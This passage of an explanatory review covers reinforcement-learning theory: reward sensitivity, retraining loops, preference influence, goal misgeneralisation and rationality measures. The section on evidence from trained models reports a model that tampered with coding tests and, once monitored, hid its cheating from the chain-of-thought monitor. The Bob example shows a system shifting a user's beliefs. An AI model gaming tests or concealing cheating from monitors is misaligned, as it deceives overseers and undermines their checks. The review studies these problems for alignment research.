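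Xu proves a similar result for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for choosing more randomly. If the bonus has weight α, the share of probability that moves is at most δ/(2α(1−γ)). For a one-step task with δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out, although the true maximum is 76%. Xu also points out that this stability requires the policy to keep some probability on worse responses.

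A developer can roughly estimate δ before training by fitting the reward model several times with different random seeds, subtracting each prompt's average score, and comparing the results. If the scores typically differ by 0.1 between seeds, even on sampled responses, the resulting policies could be very different at β = 0.05.

### Evidence from trained language models

Xu also uses the theory to explain published experiments, but this evidence is weaker than the proofs. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini trained on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. In a follow-up, researchers penalized the model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor almost never detected the cheating that remained.

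Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another. But the theorem concerns tiny changes in reward near a tie, and Xu acknowledges that the size of the reward change here is unknown. A simpler explanation is that the new reward was higher for hidden cheating than for visible cheating, so a policy that maximises it would hide its cheating even if policies always changed smoothly.

Another of Xu's examples, a method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning, has the same problem. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below a target length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, a large share of the reward for being correct, even though Xu describes the length term as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers.

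Xu's own experiment comes closer to testing the theory. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model for text and images with three reward models, covering safety, human values and general requests. A slight change to the safety reward model shifted results on a range of safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect. However, Xu compared only one trained model per set-up, and notes elsewhere that random noise in training makes results vary between runs. Two different training frameworks gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs with an unchanged reward would be a better test.

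### Retraining when the environment responds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies retraining in environments that respond to the deployed policy. One of its examples is a recommender system that affects who uses a platform. Developers deploy a policy, observe the changed environment, find the best policy for it and deploy that one. This process can settle only on a performatively stable policy, which is the best policy for the environment it creates. This is similar to a ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem.

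A stable policy need not be the best one available. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a system takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b. With ε = 0.2, if the system always takes b, both rewards are 0.5, so retraining need not change the policy. When θ = 0.25, the rewards are 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, for an average of 0.525. No other policy has a higher average, but retraining would change this one because b has the higher reward.

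Retraining may also never settle. Suppose the developer adds a KL penalty with weight β to this example, with a reference policy that takes each action half the time. If the last policy took action a with probability θ, the retrained one takes it with probability σ(−0.4θ/β). At β = 0.1, the share of a goes from 50% to 12%, then 38%, then 18%, and eventually settles at 26%, which happens to be close to the best share. At β = 0.05, it ends up alternating between about 45% and 3%. The stronger penalty lets retraining settle because it makes each new policy depend less on the previous one.

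Mandal and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They assume that the rewards and the transition probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy's behaviour. They also add a quadratic penalty, with weight λ, that favours spreading behaviour over many states and actions. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised task if

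λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1−γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions respond.

This condition is very strict. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = ε_p = 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total return is at most 10, so the policy would hardly depend on the reward under such a large penalty. Much weaker penalties can be enough in practice. In a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining converged with λ = 1 unless the other agents reacted very sharply to the learner's policy.

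Real users may also take time to adapt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this by making the environment depend on its own past as well as on the current policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods all aim for a stable policy, which may be suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

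### Refitted reward models and changing preferences

A similar loop arises when developers refit a reward model to new feedback, because raters judge the current policy's outputs. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses the supervised version, in which a model influences the data for its next fit. Repeated refitting converges if the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and changes in the model change the data little enough. A neural reward model's loss doesn't meet the first condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

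The policy can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings total −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three.

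Each version of Bob has coherent preferences, so the axioms can't determine which version the system should serve. The best policy depends on that choice:

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Shows him the theories if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | Shows him the theories even if there is only one step |
| Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a non-believer, but keeps showing him the theories if he starts as a believer |
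| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either can encourage unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They argue that ordinary training on human feedback resembles the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

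Refitting the reward model periodically may not help. If Bob has become a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will reward the existing policy. The loop then has two stable outcomes, one for each version of Bob, and the starting point can determine which one it reaches. A developer can't tell which outcome the loop has reached just from seeing that the reward model and the policy have stopped changing.

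Forbidding all influence would also rule out useful systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe a harmful or a welcome change, depending on the story attached to them. Whether an influence is legitimate therefore has to be judged separately, because it can't be determined from the reward values alone.

### Behaviour in new situations

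A policy can fail even if the reward is correct and nobody's preferences change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still played competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

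This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and requires that the model also be capable of achieving the intended goal. A test of the CoinRun reward would have found no fault, because the reward was correct. The training levels didn't distinguish reaching the coin from moving right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of those levels greatly reduced the problem.

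*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that when training stops slightly short of the optimum, rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to prevent a policy that pursues the substitute. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in 0.1% of training situations. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the optimum may produce it. If the goals conflict in 90% of situations after deployment, and pursuing the substitute loses more than 0.5 each time, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely it is to do so.

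They propose training on the situations in which the current policy has the most regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most ε, it loses at most ε after deployment, whatever mix of those situations it meets. In grid-world experiments, policies trained with existing methods of this type misgeneralised less than policies trained on randomly sampled situations, though they sometimes still did. The approach also needs a correct reward in the rare situations it selects, where a learned reward model probably has the least data.

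Agents may have quite orderly preferences outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. Each agent had either one goal or two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, making 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent favoured in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were close to coherent, although the training reward had never compared the two objects in a pair.

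The preferences depended on the whole training history. Goals learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second reward didn't involve them, and reversing the two stages could change the result substantially. Two agents that finish training on the same reward function can therefore pursue different goals in other situations.

It is also hard to guess which feature of a goal an agent will follow. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young developed a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. A developer might one day use such a model before training, but the evidence so far comes only from mazes.

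### Measuring the trained policy

Because the training history matters as well as the reward, some checks have to wait until training is over. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose one based on the agent's actions. The rational value loss of action a in state s is

Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a),

where Q* is the true optimal value in the deployment environment and a° is the best action there. In the driving example, setting off is worth 4 and staying parked is worth 0, so a car that stays parked has a loss of 4. Adding up the expected losses over a whole course of behaviour gives the expected rational value risk, which equals the policy's regret in deployment.

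Developers rarely know the true values in deployment. Qian and colleagues therefore define a version of these values for the training environment and prove a bound on the gap between the two. One part of the gap comes from differences between the environments, and its bound can grow with the square of the episode length. The other part comes from learning on a limited number of episodes.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With 100 steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 100, but after a million training episodes one term of the bound is still about 64 at 95% confidence. Another term doesn't shrink with more episodes. The theory is more useful for suggesting what affects the gap. In two small simulated tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking, Qian and colleagues found that regularising the network and varying the training environment helped, while changing the environment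 after training did harm.

"Rational" here means choosing the action with the highest value, so which action is rational depends on the reward function that defines value. If a crash returns −500 instead of −50, staying parked has a loss of 0 and setting off has a loss of 41.
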